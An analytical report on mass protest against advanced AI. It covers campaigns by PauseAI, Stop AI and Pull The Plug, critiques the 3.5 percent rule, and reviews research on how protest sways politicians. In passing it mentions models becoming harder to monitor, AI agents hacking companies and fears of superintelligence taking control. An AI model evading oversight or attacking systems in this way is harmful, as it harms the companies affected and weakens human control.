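# Can mass public mobilization shape the development of advanced AI?

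## Who is mobilizing over AI, and what would count as success?

Public mobilization over artificial intelligence (AI) means drawing large numbers of people into collective action, such as protests, strikes, boycotts, petitions or organized voting, to change what AI companies and governments do. Such mobilization is recent. In 2025 a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest, wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that resistance to AI amounted to a few disconnected cases with no mass movement behind them. By the end of 2026 protesters had marched on the offices of the leading AI companies in London and San Francisco, and several groups had been founded to organize this kind of action.

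Organizers mostly work through campaigns, which are sustained series of actions with a stated demand and a named target. A single march is not a campaign. People disagree about whether campaigns can change the trajectory of AI, meaning how fast companies develop advanced AI, what kinds of systems they build, who builds them, where, and under what rules. Some want a mass movement to change that trajectory, some think such a movement would do harm, and others doubt it would matter much either way.

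AI is already very widely used. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). The best public models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Oversight has not kept up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

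### Three kinds of campaign

The most local campaigns come from residents who oppose data centers, the large buildings full of computer chips that companies use to train AI models and answer users' requests. Residents object to the demand for electricity and water, the noise and the loss of land. They usually ask the council or county board that grants permits to refuse a project or pass a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new permits. Someone can join such a campaign without any opinion about AI. In Britain, the group Global Action Plan coordinated several data center demonstrations over one weekend in February 2026, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

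Workers and their unions mainly target employers, seeking limits on replacing people with AI and a say in how managers use it. When Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023, their demands included safeguards against AI-generated scripts and digital replicas of performers. Many illustrators, authors and musicians have no single employer to strike against. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) describes how some have turned to politics over copyright, jobs and creative control. One picture-book artist who made a flag for a London march told Transformer that AI was scraping her community's work and replacing the people who made it.

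The third kind of campaign comes from groups that fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. They think it could destroy humanity or permanently take control of the future from humans. They target national governments and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. PauseAI, an international nonprofit that began in 2023, holds marches and lobbies for a pause, in which an international treaty would halt the training of more capable general-purpose AI. Stop AI, a group from the San Francisco Bay Area, demands a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience. Humans First, an American group, draws a populist, largely conservative public into the opposition to AI companies.

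These campaigns partly overlap. Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull The Plug in Britain in late 2025 as a popular movement on AI. Its *About Us* page says the group is not anti-AI and asks the government to fund binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then decide. Its form *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* let people join a December march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* also includes housing campaigners and schoolchildren among those involved. It is unclear whether people with such different grievances can stay united.

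### What a campaign could change

The demands target different aspects of AI development. PauseAI focuses on its pace. Others want to ban a kind of system. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, more than 100 people gathered outside the company to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026). Residents contest where companies build. Pull The Plug is mainly concerned with the rules and who writes them. A musician at one of its marches wanted AI to be licensed for legitimate uses instead of banned outright.

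A campaign can succeed on one of these without affecting the others. If a county refuses a data center, the company may build in the next county and train the same model on the same schedule. Local refusals slow AI development only when there are enough of them to make computing power scarce. A union contract may keep AI scripts out of a studio without any effect on the models that developers train. Even a pause might delay superintelligence without changing its design, unless researchers used the time to learn how to control it. Since "a victory against AI" could mean many things, it helps to ask which part of AI's trajectory changed.

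### Five stages of influence

It also helps to ask how far a victory went toward changing AI itself. Several steps separate a street protest from that change, and a campaign can stall at any of them.

| Stage | What the campaign has gained | How it can fail from there |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Voters, journalists and officials discuss the issue | The news moves on, or officials listen and do nothing |
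| Promise | A politician or executive commits in public to act | The commitment is vague, conditional or binds nobody |
| Rule | A law, permit decision, contract or binding policy exists | Legislators add exemptions, postpone it or repeal it |
| Enforcement | Someone checks compliance and penalizes breaches | Inspectors lack money, access or political backing |
| Changed development | Companies build differently, more slowly or elsewhere | A rival company or another country does the work instead |

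Each step is harder for the target than the last. A minister gives up nothing by discussing AI risk and little by promising action. Passing a law takes parliamentary time and means opposing an industry that the same government may be courting for investment. Enforcement costs money every year, long after the protests end, and the officials responsible may never have met the protesters. By the last step, the outcome depends partly on companies and governments that the campaign never targeted.

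Britain in 2026 illustrates the early steps. In a press release for a February march, PauseAI (2026) complained that ministers had promised to make AI safety a priority but had brought no legislation, "not even a consultation". Attention grew a great deal over the year. By September more than 70 parliamentarians were pressing the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). Later that month Burnham said that governments, not technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). That is a loose sort of promise, since a government that makes those decisions may choose to go faster. On October 14 the House of Commons Library, Parliament's research service, noted that the country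 still had no law specific to AI, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS.

Companies also make promises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that he would support a pause in principle, and PauseAI asked the other chief executives to say the same. PauseAI called their public support the first step toward binding international regulation. This does seem to be only a first step, since an executive can favor a pause in principle for years while the company keeps training models.

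The stages do not always come in this order. Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program to use AI in drone warfare, and Waging Nonviolence credits them with getting the company to back out. No law or regulator forced it to. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, so the protest changed who did the work, but it is much less clear whether it changed what they built.

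### Influence means a difference

A campaign has influence only to the extent that outcomes differ from what would have happened without it. This is hard to establish because campaigns tend to grow when decision makers are already shifting their positions. For example, Hassabis made his remark before the February march, so the marchers could build on it but could not have caused it.

Sympathetic accounts quite easily get the cause of a policy win wrong. Waging Nonviolence says that police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and that activists who rallied around the case forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology. Activists may well deserve credit for San Francisco's ban, but Williams's arrest cannot be the reason for it, because the city passed the ban in May 2019 and police arrested him in January 2020.

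The British events of September 2026 pose a subtler version of the problem. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*), after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Parliamentarians and the prime minister could read the same stories. The order of events fits two explanations. The news may have moved everybody at once, in which case Burnham would have spoken as he did even if PauseAI had never existed. Or three years of campaigning may have given politicians a ready-made demand to take up when the news broke.

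Better evidence would come from comparing similar places with and without a campaign, or from records of what officials and executives had planned before the pressure began. Such evidence can also reveal influence that nobody noticed. For example, a company may quietly drop a site because it expects a fight, and a campaign that won no new law may still have prevented a worse one.

### How large the protests have been

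Turnout is the easiest part of mobilization to count, and for AI it has been small. PauseAI UK held its first protest in 2023 outside Google DeepMind's London office. Joseph Miller, now the group's director, told Foot that he was one of two people who took part. A PauseAI protest in London in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people.

On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and Pull The Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull The Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion assembly afterward. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever held specifically on AI. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reported that "hundreds" walked from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on July 11. Protests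 in other cities have been smaller. A rally at Berlin's Brandenburg Gate on November 1 drew about 90 people, by the organizers' own count (PauseAI Deutschland, *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel*, 2026).

Two more London marches followed, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. The Turkish state news agency reported hundreds of people at the PauseAI march on November 21, in Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, while CiudadCCS reported close to a thousand. An estimate of several hundred to a thousand is probably as exact as these reports allow. If turnout was near the top of that range, this was the largest of these marches.

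The evidence for December 5 is weaker. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug organized the March Against The Machines that day, which featured giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg and demands about data centers as well as AI itself. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), on a small specialist news site, reported a turnout of hundreds. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), on an Indian news site, described the same route and heads but gave no count.

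March attendance understates mobilization in some ways. It leaves out residents who turn up at permit hearings rather than outside OpenAI, and the Hollywood strikes, which involved far more people than any AI march. Sign-up counts overstate mobilization, because even if everyone at the November march had joined PauseAI's list in September, they would have been a small fraction of it.

The organizers' best answer to the small totals is growth. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimates that PauseAI's protests double in size every seven months and describes a hypothetical march of a million people in Westminster, after which the prime minister commits to opening negotiations on a global pause. London's figures for 2026 roughly fit that rate, but they are very few data points, and growth is easier when starting from a handful of people. Even if the rate held, going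 from 1,000 marchers to a million would take ten doublings, or nearly six years. A commenter compared the projection with a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts across the board by February 2029. At the same growth rate, a march at that time would draw roughly 10,000 to 15,000 people. Even the hypothetical march of a million would win only a promise to negotiate, which is the second of the five stages.

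Some organizers measure themselves against 3.5 percent of the population, the level of participation that supposedly guarantees success. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people.

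## What does the 3.5 percent rule say, and does it apply to AI?

The 3.5 percent rule is an observation about revolutions. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, found that almost no government has survived a nonviolent campaign in which 3.5 percent of the population joined a peak event, usually a mass demonstration. Chenoweth presented the figure in a 2013 TED talk, and activists, journalists and eventually some AI protesters took it up. Robson (2019) gave the best-known version in *The '3.5% rule'*, an article for the BBC, writing that protests that reach the threshold "have never failed to bring about change".

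Chenoweth's claim was narrower than that. It was based on campaigns to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying army or secede from a state. AI campaigners want governments to pass new laws, refuse permits or sign a treaty. Whether they can learn anything from the rule depends on what the data included and why campaigns with big crowds tended to win.

### How the researchers built the data

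Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) traces the project to a 2006 workshop on civil resistance, meaning unarmed struggle through protests, strikes, boycotts and other refusals to cooperate. Chenoweth, then finishing a doctorate on terrorism, thought the success stories in the workshop's readings might be outliers, since unarmed movements had also failed in Hungary in 1956, Burma in 1988 and Tiananmen Square. Maria Stephan, a political scientist also at the workshop, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would settle the question. They spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, and their book *Why Civil Resistance Works* was published in 2011.

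A struggle counted as a campaign if it had at least 1,000 participants and used a continuous series of observable tactics to pursue a political objective. The objective had to be "maximalist", meaning regime change, the end of an occupation, or secession. A campaign counted as nonviolent if violence played an insignificant part in it, so a mostly peaceful uprising with some rioting could still qualify.

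For a full success, the campaign had to achieve its stated goal within a year of its peak and make a discernible difference to the outcome. (Kyle Matthews, a researcher and climate activist in New Zealand, gives a looser deadline, two years from the campaign's end, in Matthews (2020), *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*.) Campaigns that won major concessions but missed their goal counted as limited successes. These strict rules produce some odd results. India's independence movement, the model for many later campaigns, was only a limited success because the British took more than a year to leave. The American civil rights movement is not included because it did not try to overthrow the government.

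Peak participation is the number of people at a campaign's largest single event, not the total over the years, as a share of the population. For nonviolent campaigns, that event was usually a mass demonstration, while for armed ones the researchers used the maximum number of fighters, according to an overview by Commons Library, an online library for campaigners. Chenoweth regards the crowd as the visible part of a much larger group of sympathizers, whose size nobody can know without good polling.

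Chenoweth found the threshold only after the book was out, while preparing for a workshop with activists. Every campaign in the data that had passed 3.5 percent had won. The political scientist Mark Lichbach had already argued in *The Rebel's Dilemma* (1995) that governments could not withstand an active challenge from about 5 percent of their people. Chenoweth tested that claim and arrived at a lower figure.

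The wording has changed since. An early version, quoted in the forum thread *Civil resistance and the 3.5% rule*, required "active and sustained participation" by 3.5 percent of the population, while later versions refer to a single peak event. The difference matters for campaign planners because a one-day march could meet the later definition, but the earlier one seems to require months of strikes and noncooperation. The data measure the single event, but the campaigns in the data were long struggles that included such an event, and the average nonviolent one lasted about three years.

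### How much a few cases can prove

Few campaigns can have reached the 3.5 percent threshold. The original data covered just over 100 nonviolent campaigns, according to *XR* (Carlyle 2019), an article for the pacifist newspaper Peace News. Somewhat more than half of them succeeded, and Chenoweth says most successful movements never reached the threshold. If every campaign that reached it succeeded, there were at most about 30 such campaigns.

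An unbroken record of that length is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose that campaigns above the threshold have some true chance of success, *p*, and that all *n* of them have won. The probability of such a record is *p* to the power *n*. A standard 95 percent confidence interval includes every value of *p* that gives the record at least a 2.5 percent chance, so its lower end is the *n*th root of 0.025. For 20 wins out of 20, that is 83 percent, which means the record is compatible with a true failure rate of one in six. Here is the same calculation for three illustrative sample sizes, along with the interval if two of the campaigns had failed.

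| Campaigns above 3.5 percent | Lowest plausible success rate if all won | Plausible range if two failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69 percent | 44 to 97 percent |
| 20 | 83 percent | 68 to 99 percent |
| 30 | 88 percent | 78 to 99 percent |

Ruling out a failure rate of 5 percent by this standard would take 72 straight wins. The table also overstates the evidence, because it treats the campaigns as separate experiments. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all appear in the data as successes from 1989, but all three outcomes depended on the same weakening Soviet government, so they provide less evidence than three wins in unconnected countries would.

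The way Chenoweth arrived at the number is also a problem. In any list of campaigns where size helps at all, every campaign larger than the largest failure will have succeeded by definition. A threshold found this way marks the size of the largest failure so far, which need not be a point at which anything changes for the government. The rule needs testing on new cases, where it has not held up well.

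Bahrain is the clearest exception. Its 2011 to 2014 uprising drew over 6 percent of the population at its peak and still failed decisively, according to *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024; first circulated in 2020). Saudi Arabia sent troops to help suppress the uprising. Harvard Magazine also lists Brunei as a country where a movement passed 3.5 percent and lost. By the original method, the threshold would now have to be above 6 percent.

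Chenoweth has responded by downgrading the rule to a "rule of thumb", a tendency rather than a law. Chenoweth describes 3.5 percent as a statistic about past movements and warns that reaching it without a broader public constituency does not guarantee success. Chenoweth also thinks organization, momentum and strategic leadership are probably as important as numbers and often have to come first. Still, larger campaigns did win more often, and the evidence for that pattern is better than the evidence for any particular cutoff.

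Some critics think the data are also missing failures. Nonviolent campaigns that fizzle out seldom make the international news, while armed revolts leave bodies and records even when they fail. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, describes an earlier search by the political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq, who found 13 South American campaigns missing from the data. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth accepted that the first version of the data had gaps but replied that Lehoucq may have applied different criteria. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main statistical result, that nonviolence works better than violence.

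This is a serious problem for the comparison with violence, but a smaller one for the claim about size. Historians could easily overlook a failed movement of 2,000 people, but probably not one that brought out one in every 30 inhabitants. If the missing failures are mostly small campaigns, then small campaigns succeeded less often than the data show, and the advantage of size is larger than it appears.

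### Why campaigns win less often now

Civil resistance has become much less successful since Chenoweth and Stephan collected their cases. About 65 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34 percent since 2010. Armed revolts have also become less effective, so the decline does not seem specific to peaceful protest.

Raw success rates can mislead because the mix of countries and causes changes from decade to decade. In *Only a Moment in Time*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this. Using a different dataset covering 1900 to 2019, they tested whether a country with a mass mobilization under way was more likely to become a democracy, and allowed the size of the effect to vary over time. They found a positive effect from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, strongest in the late 1990s, and no detectable effect before or after. A transition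 to democracy is not quite the same as a campaign achieving its goals, but the result suggests that the success rates in Chenoweth and Stephan's data are a product of their period. Those data end in 2006, shortly after the effect was strongest.

In the talk *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth (2025) mostly blames governments that learned from one another. They train soldiers to expect friendly protesters and to see them as foreign agents. They pay off the ruler's inner circle, purge officers of doubtful loyalty and split up the security forces so that one unit's defection does not spread. Chenoweth's earlier essay, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, argued that movements had also changed. They had come to rely heavily on street demonstrations, which convey less of a sense of crisis now that they can be arranged quickly online. A crowd that once took months to organize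 may now result from a widely shared post.

Most of these explanations concern dictatorships. The talk's most relevant finding for AI comes from new data that Chenoweth and a colleague, Sooyeon Kang, have compiled on reform movements, including labor, environmental, racial justice and civil rights campaigns. Over the past couple of decades, opponents have defeated these movements at rising rates, while outright wins have stayed roughly flat and partial concessions have become rarer. An AI campaign is a reform movement in this sense, and partial concessions are most of what it can hope for in its early years.

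### Is a huge crowd a cause or a symptom?

Even a perfect correlation between large protests and victory would not show that the protests caused the victory. David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, makes this objection in Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025). He points out that millions of people may be able to protest peacefully only if the police are tolerant or incompetent, or the authorities are unable to crack down. The movement probably also needs very broad support already, and help from churches, unions or other large institutions. Each of these conditions would help it win regardless of how many people turned up on a given day.

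A commenter on the forum thread about the rule showed how large such an illusion can get, using the related claim that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. In the commenter's example, causes have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, only those with less than a 10 percent chance turn violent, and violence triples their chances. The violent campaigns then win 15 percent of the time and the peaceful ones 55 percent. Someone who saw only those success rates would conclude that violence backfires, even though it tripled the chances of the campaigns that used it. Crowd sizes could mislead in the same way if people join protests once they sense that a government is finished, because the biggest crowds would then gather where the government was about to fall anyway.

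Chenoweth partly answers the objection that large movements won only where anyone would have won. The original study found no statistical link between success and a country's wealth, geography, demographics or military power. But a rich, well-armed regime can still be close to collapse. National statistics don't capture that kind of fragility, and protesters may well notice it before researchers do.

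The better reply, I think many readers of this literature would say, comes from what happened inside particular countries.

In Serbia in 2000, police officers in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators who had come to force out the president, Slobodan Milošević. Some later explained that they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. The crowd's size contributed to their refusal by making it more likely that they would know someone there. But Milošević's hold on power was already weak enough for officers to risk disobeying, and the data don't show how much each factor mattered.

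Organizers should aim for 3.5 percent if crowds cause victories, but if crowds mostly reflect a movement's strength, aiming for the number could mean working for years on turnout and neglecting whatever makes a movement strong. Rupert Read, then a spokesperson for the climate group Extinction Rebellion, told fellow activists in 2019 that the movements that reached 3.5 percent had never been trying to reach it. He said they were trying to win over their country, and the turnout followed. Chenoweth has similarly pointed out that the campaigns in the data took place before anyone had heard of the rule, so nobody knows whether it holds for people who set out to meet it.

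### From toppling regimes to changing policy

Extinction Rebellion set out to meet the 3.5 percent threshold. Its American branch told supporters that governments "inevitably concede or collapse" when 3.5 percent of a population resists for long enough, and one of its videos included the text "3.5% Participation = Always Successful". Roger Hallam, a co-founder, called it scientifically illiterate to say that this would not happen, and added almost immediately that it was happening in a Western democracy for the first time.

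Matthews, who belonged to the group, collected these statements and compared them with the data. He found no nonviolent campaigns in the data from the United States, Britain, Australia, New Zealand, France or Italy. He also found no campaigns asking an elected parliament for an environmental law, and no unions striking over pay. Germany and Poland appear only for resistance to foreign occupation or Soviet domination. When a radio interviewer asked Chenoweth in 2016 whether the findings applied to reform campaigns in democracies, Chenoweth answered, "we don't know yet". Matthews concluded that the group was choosing its main tactic, mass disruption in capital cities, based on evidence from different kinds of campaigns.

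He also argued that the mistake spread because activists can rarely measure whether a tactic works, so they copy the ones that get noticed. In the 1980s, American students built replica shantytowns on campus to press their colleges to sell investments tied to apartheid South Africa. The tactic spread quickly because it attracted media coverage, yet colleges with shantytowns divested more slowly than colleges without them. The 3.5 percent figure can spread even more easily than a photogenic protest because it is a round number from a Harvard professor.

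The data include no democracies, but that does not prove that the rule fails in them. Carlyle had no doubt that two million people in Britain could accomplish incredible things through mass noncooperation sustained for nine to 18 months, but he doubted that blocking roads would ever produce such a movement. One might even argue that democracies should be easier to influence, since politicians who need votes have more reason to listen to the public than dictators with armies do.

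But elected governments also have defenses that dictators lack. An autocrat often responds to a large protest with force, which can enrage the public and split the army. A democratic government can adopt a few of the demands, offer the protest leaders seats on a committee or announce a consultation, and wait for the crowd to shrink. It can also point out that it won an election. If 3.5 percent of the population protests, the 96.5 percent who stay home include most of the voters. They are also more likely to disagree or not much care than people who stay home under a dictatorship, who may sympathize but be afraid to show it.

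A climate strike in New Zealand came close to a test of the rule. On September 27, 2019, about 170,000 people took part, almost exactly 3.5 percent of the population. Greenpeace's local branch declared that this was "enough to change our world". Parliament passed a major climate law that November, but the government had introduced the bill in May. The strike may have strengthened support for the bill, but it produced nothing like the sudden surrender the rule would predict. One case cannot settle the question, though.

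### Who would defect from an AI company?

Chenoweth gives three reasons why a very large crowd might bring down a government. It does economic and political damage, it reveals and builds public sympathy, and it persuades people inside the regime to change sides. The last of these seems to matter most. A ruler needs soldiers, police, civil servants, business owners and state journalists to keep cooperating, and is in immediate danger when enough of them stop. Chenoweth calls these groups "pillars of support".

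An AI company has no soldiers, so a protest outside its office does not force anyone to choose between shooting and disobeying. But the company does need other people's cooperation, and some of them might play a role similar to that of soldiers.

In AI, researchers are the obvious candidates to defect. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI organizers da Rui and Fournes use the term "elite defection" for researchers who leave AI companies over safety. The analogy fits in that insiders have knowledge and credibility that protesters lack. But Milošević had nobody else to send on the day the Belgrade police stood aside, whereas a company that loses a researcher can hire another, perhaps from a rival, and the one who left may go to work for a competitor.

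Refusing from inside a company is probably closer to what the police did. Waging Nonviolence credits a staff revolt with pushing Google out of Project Maven, a contract the company lost after people whose labor it needed objected to one use of that labor while keeping their jobs. It is much less certain that employees would do the same over the company's main product, since the value of their pay and shares depends on it.

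Investors and customers could withhold money, and research on civil resistance is somewhat encouraging about this tactic. Chenoweth has found that boycotts and strikes often weaken a regime more than massive demonstrations do. Because security forces are now less likely to defect, Chenoweth advises movements to work on business elites instead, and recent research with Zoe Marks and Andrew Hocking suggests that well-chosen targets can set off a cascade of defections even when few people take part. If that carries over to companies, it undercuts the 3.5 percent target, because who takes part would matter more than how many, and a few large customers could have more effect than a million marchers. But large customers would need a reason to act against their own commercial interest, and most of them buy AI because they find it useful.

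That leaves legislators, who can compel a company to stop whether or not its staff and investors agree. They are also the people a crowd can most plausibly influence. Meyer, discussing protests against President Trump, notes that large numbers can embolden politicians who already agree but are timid about it. PauseAI met one such politician at its Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. This is a sensible route to influence, but calling it defection stretches the word, because a legislator who changes her mind about AI stays in office and the government stays in power. The relevant evidence therefore comes from studies of ordinary protest and lobbying in democracies, where nobody has found a 3.5 percent threshold.

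The comparison between AI companies and regimes fits best when protesters make the most extreme demands. Most companies could survive an audit or a licensing rule, but a permanent ban on general-purpose AI would end a company that builds nothing else. Its leaders would have about as much reason to resist as a ruler facing exile. But they could resist through courts, lobbyists and sympathetic officials, without needing anyone to fire on protesters.

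### What 3.5 percent would require

The threshold is about 12 million people in the United States and about 2.4 million in the United Kingdom. The largest of the London marches in 2026 drew perhaps 1,000 people, or 0.0014 percent of the British population. Attendance would have to grow 2,400-fold to reach the British threshold, which would take about six and a half years if it kept doubling every seven months, as *One year of PauseAI UK* estimates.

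Other causes have come closer to 3.5 percent but still fallen well short. The Harvard Kennedy School reports an estimate by Chenoweth's team that between 2 million and 4.8 million people joined the "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump on June 14, 2025, in more than 2,150 places. Counted as a single event, that is between 0.6 and 1.4 percent of Americans. These protests were among the largest in the country's history. Their subject dominated the news, and most of the opposition party's voters sympathized with them. An AI movement would need at least two and a half times as many people to reach 3.5 percent.

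It is also unclear which population the 3.5 percent should be taken from. The rule concerns one national government and its own people. Residents fighting a data center need to persuade a county board, and in a county of 100,000, a few hundred people at a hearing could be enough, even though 3.5 percent would be 3,500. A global pause needs several governments to agree, and 12 million Americans protesting for a treaty might persuade the US government but not China's. In China, 3.5 percent would be about 49 million people, and the government does not permit such protests. Combining the countries' populations does not help either, because there is no world government to pressure.

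Needing agreement from several governments also lowers the odds of success. If reaching the threshold gave protesters an 80 percent chance of moving each of three governments, and the decisions were independent, the chance of all three agreeing would be only about half. In practice, the decisions would affect one another. PauseAI expects the disadvantages of holding out to grow as more countries sign up, which would improve the odds, but a government that expects its rivals to cheat may refuse to go first. Either way, the number of protesters in any one capital would be a small factor in whether all the governments agree.

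A treaty also has to last. Researchers can record a campaign against a dictator as a success within the year if the dictator flees, but a pause would have to survive elections, lobbying and the temptation to resume development for as long as the danger remained. Chenoweth cautions that even revolutions that succeed with 3.5 percent of the population can later unravel.

### Do AI campaigners rely on the rule?

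At least one group, Stop AI, has applied the rule to AI. In an undated proposal, it plans to reach the threshold in the United States through civil disobedience and ordinary protests, and writes, "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development." The group wants governments to permanently ban the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smarter than people, and to destroy existing general-purpose models. The Register's *We meet the protesters who want to ban Artificial General Intelligence* (February 2025) also reported the 3.5 percent target.

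The group knows that its evidence comes from struggles against tyranny, but it argues that the American government is tyrannical too because it refuses to protect people from AI. That argument does not make the United States resemble the cases in the data, where tyranny meant things like secret police and foreign armies. In the same proposal, the group then says that the statistic is "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest", which is a far weaker and more defensible claim.

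Stop AI does not depend entirely on the 3.5 percent figure. It argues that Just Stop Oil, a British group known for blocking roads, won an end to new oil and gas licenses with far less than 1 percent of the population, and that a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers. If that is right, the campaign would not need 12 million people. However, the proposal offers no evidence that the roadblocks caused the change in licensing policy. Stop AI plans to help people in China and Russia resist their governments once the American campaign has won, and says it is still looking for contacts in both countries.

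By February 2026, Stop AI's website was using less specific language. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quotes it as promising that nonviolent movements can succeed quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate". It is unclear whether Stop AI has dropped the 3.5 percent figure or just stopped leading with it.

PauseAI relies on a different theory. Da Rui and Fournes want a constituency that politicians "can see and count", of voters who write letters, attend events and remember the issue at the next election. On this view, protests show politicians how large and serious that constituency is. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a pause: a visible public mandate, agreement among elites, political will in several major governments, a ready technical framework, and an organization able to act when an event suddenly creates an opportunity. PauseAI expects to contribute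 to the first, third and fifth, and to leave most of the rest to experts and policy groups.

PauseAI's version avoids most of the objections to the 3.5 percent rule because it does not depend on defections or a fixed level of turnout. It depends on whether politicians and companies in democracies respond to protests far below any revolutionary threshold. It is also harder to test than a promise of victory at 12 million people, because "visible enough" does not specify a number.

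## How does protest change what governments and companies do?

Protests in a democracy can influence decisions even when far less than 3.5 percent of the population takes part. They can give politicians information about what the public wants, make voters care more about an issue, change how people vote, and make holding out more damaging to a government or company than giving in. Most research on these effects concerns elections, laws and business practices in the United States and Western Europe. That makes it more relevant to AI campaigns than research on revolutions, though almost none of it deals with a new technology.

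### What politicians learn from a crowd

People who march because they worry about AI give up at least an afternoon, so politicians have reason to take them more seriously than people who only tell a pollster they are worried. Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, worked out what a rational leader could infer from turnout. In the model, people have private information about a policy, perhaps from how it affects their own lives, and each decides whether to protest. Some extremists protest whatever their information, to push the leader in their direction, while moderates who barely prefer one policy to another stay home. Only the moderates who care enough to protest give the leader new information by turning up.

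The leader therefore estimates how many extremists are in the crowd, subtracts them, and changes policy if the remainder passes a threshold. Suppose a minister expects 800 committed activists at any AI march in London and would reconsider her position if 2,000 other people came. A march of 1,000 would include only 200 others, which is too few, while a march of 3,000 would include 2,200, which is enough. But if the movement had grown to 2,500 committed activists, and the minister knew it, she would count only 500 others among the same 3,000 marchers. On this account, a campaign gains little by bringing its most devoted members to every event and needs to attract people the minister did not expect.

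The sociologist Charles Tilly had a longer list of what observers look for, which PauseAI has also taken up. In *Social Movements as Politics* (2004), he argued that movements put on public displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. *Demonstrating Power* (Wouters and Walgrave, 2017) tested the list on 269 Belgian politicians, each of whom watched two fictional television news reports about a march for a fairer asylum procedure. The reports differed in, for example, whether the crowd was about 500 or more than 5,000, and whether the marchers were calm or some broke shop windows. The politicians then rated, from 0 to 10, how important they found the issue, how far they agreed with the marchers and how likely they were to act. The table gives Tilly's examples of each quality and how many points the ratings changed, on average, when the marchers displayed it.

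| Quality | How protesters show it | Importance | Agreement | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Sober behavior, neat clothing, clergy or mothers with children | No clear effect | +0.38 | No clear effect |
| Unity | Matching badges or banners, singing, marching in ranks | +0.28 | +0.35 | +0.35 |
| Numbers | Full streets, signatures on petitions | +0.35 | +0.28 | +0.44 |
| Commitment | Braving bad weather, visible sacrifice | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

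These effects are modest. A march with all four qualities got an average agreement score of 6.4, against 5.3 for a march with none of them. The politicians' existing views mattered far more: those most favorable to asylum seekers would score about 8.6 on agreement, and those least favorable about 2.4. The experiment also measured only what politicians said, a few minutes after watching a clip, that they might do, not how they voted in parliament. Still, Wouters and Walgrave found no sign that politicians on the left and right reacted differently to the marchers' qualities. They expect protest to have more effect on newer issues, where politicians have less settled opinions, and AI may be one of those issues.

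The result on unity could be a problem for AI coalitions. In the disunited version, some marchers also called for peace in Syria. No Belgian politician opposed peace in Syria, yet adding that demand made the politicians less sympathetic to the asylum demand and less inclined to act on it. A march about data centers, jobs, copyright and extinction might lose support in the same way. *How Tilly's WUNC Works*, a set of three online experiments on how bystanders judge movements, suggests that movements can still benefit from bringing together supporters from many backgrounds around a single issue.

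Persuading a politician is only a first step toward changing policy. Leuschner (2024) argues that policy change becomes more likely once politicians meet protesters, listen to their demands or promote the issue within their own party. A campaign could look for these reactions long before there is a bill to vote on.

### Salience and votes

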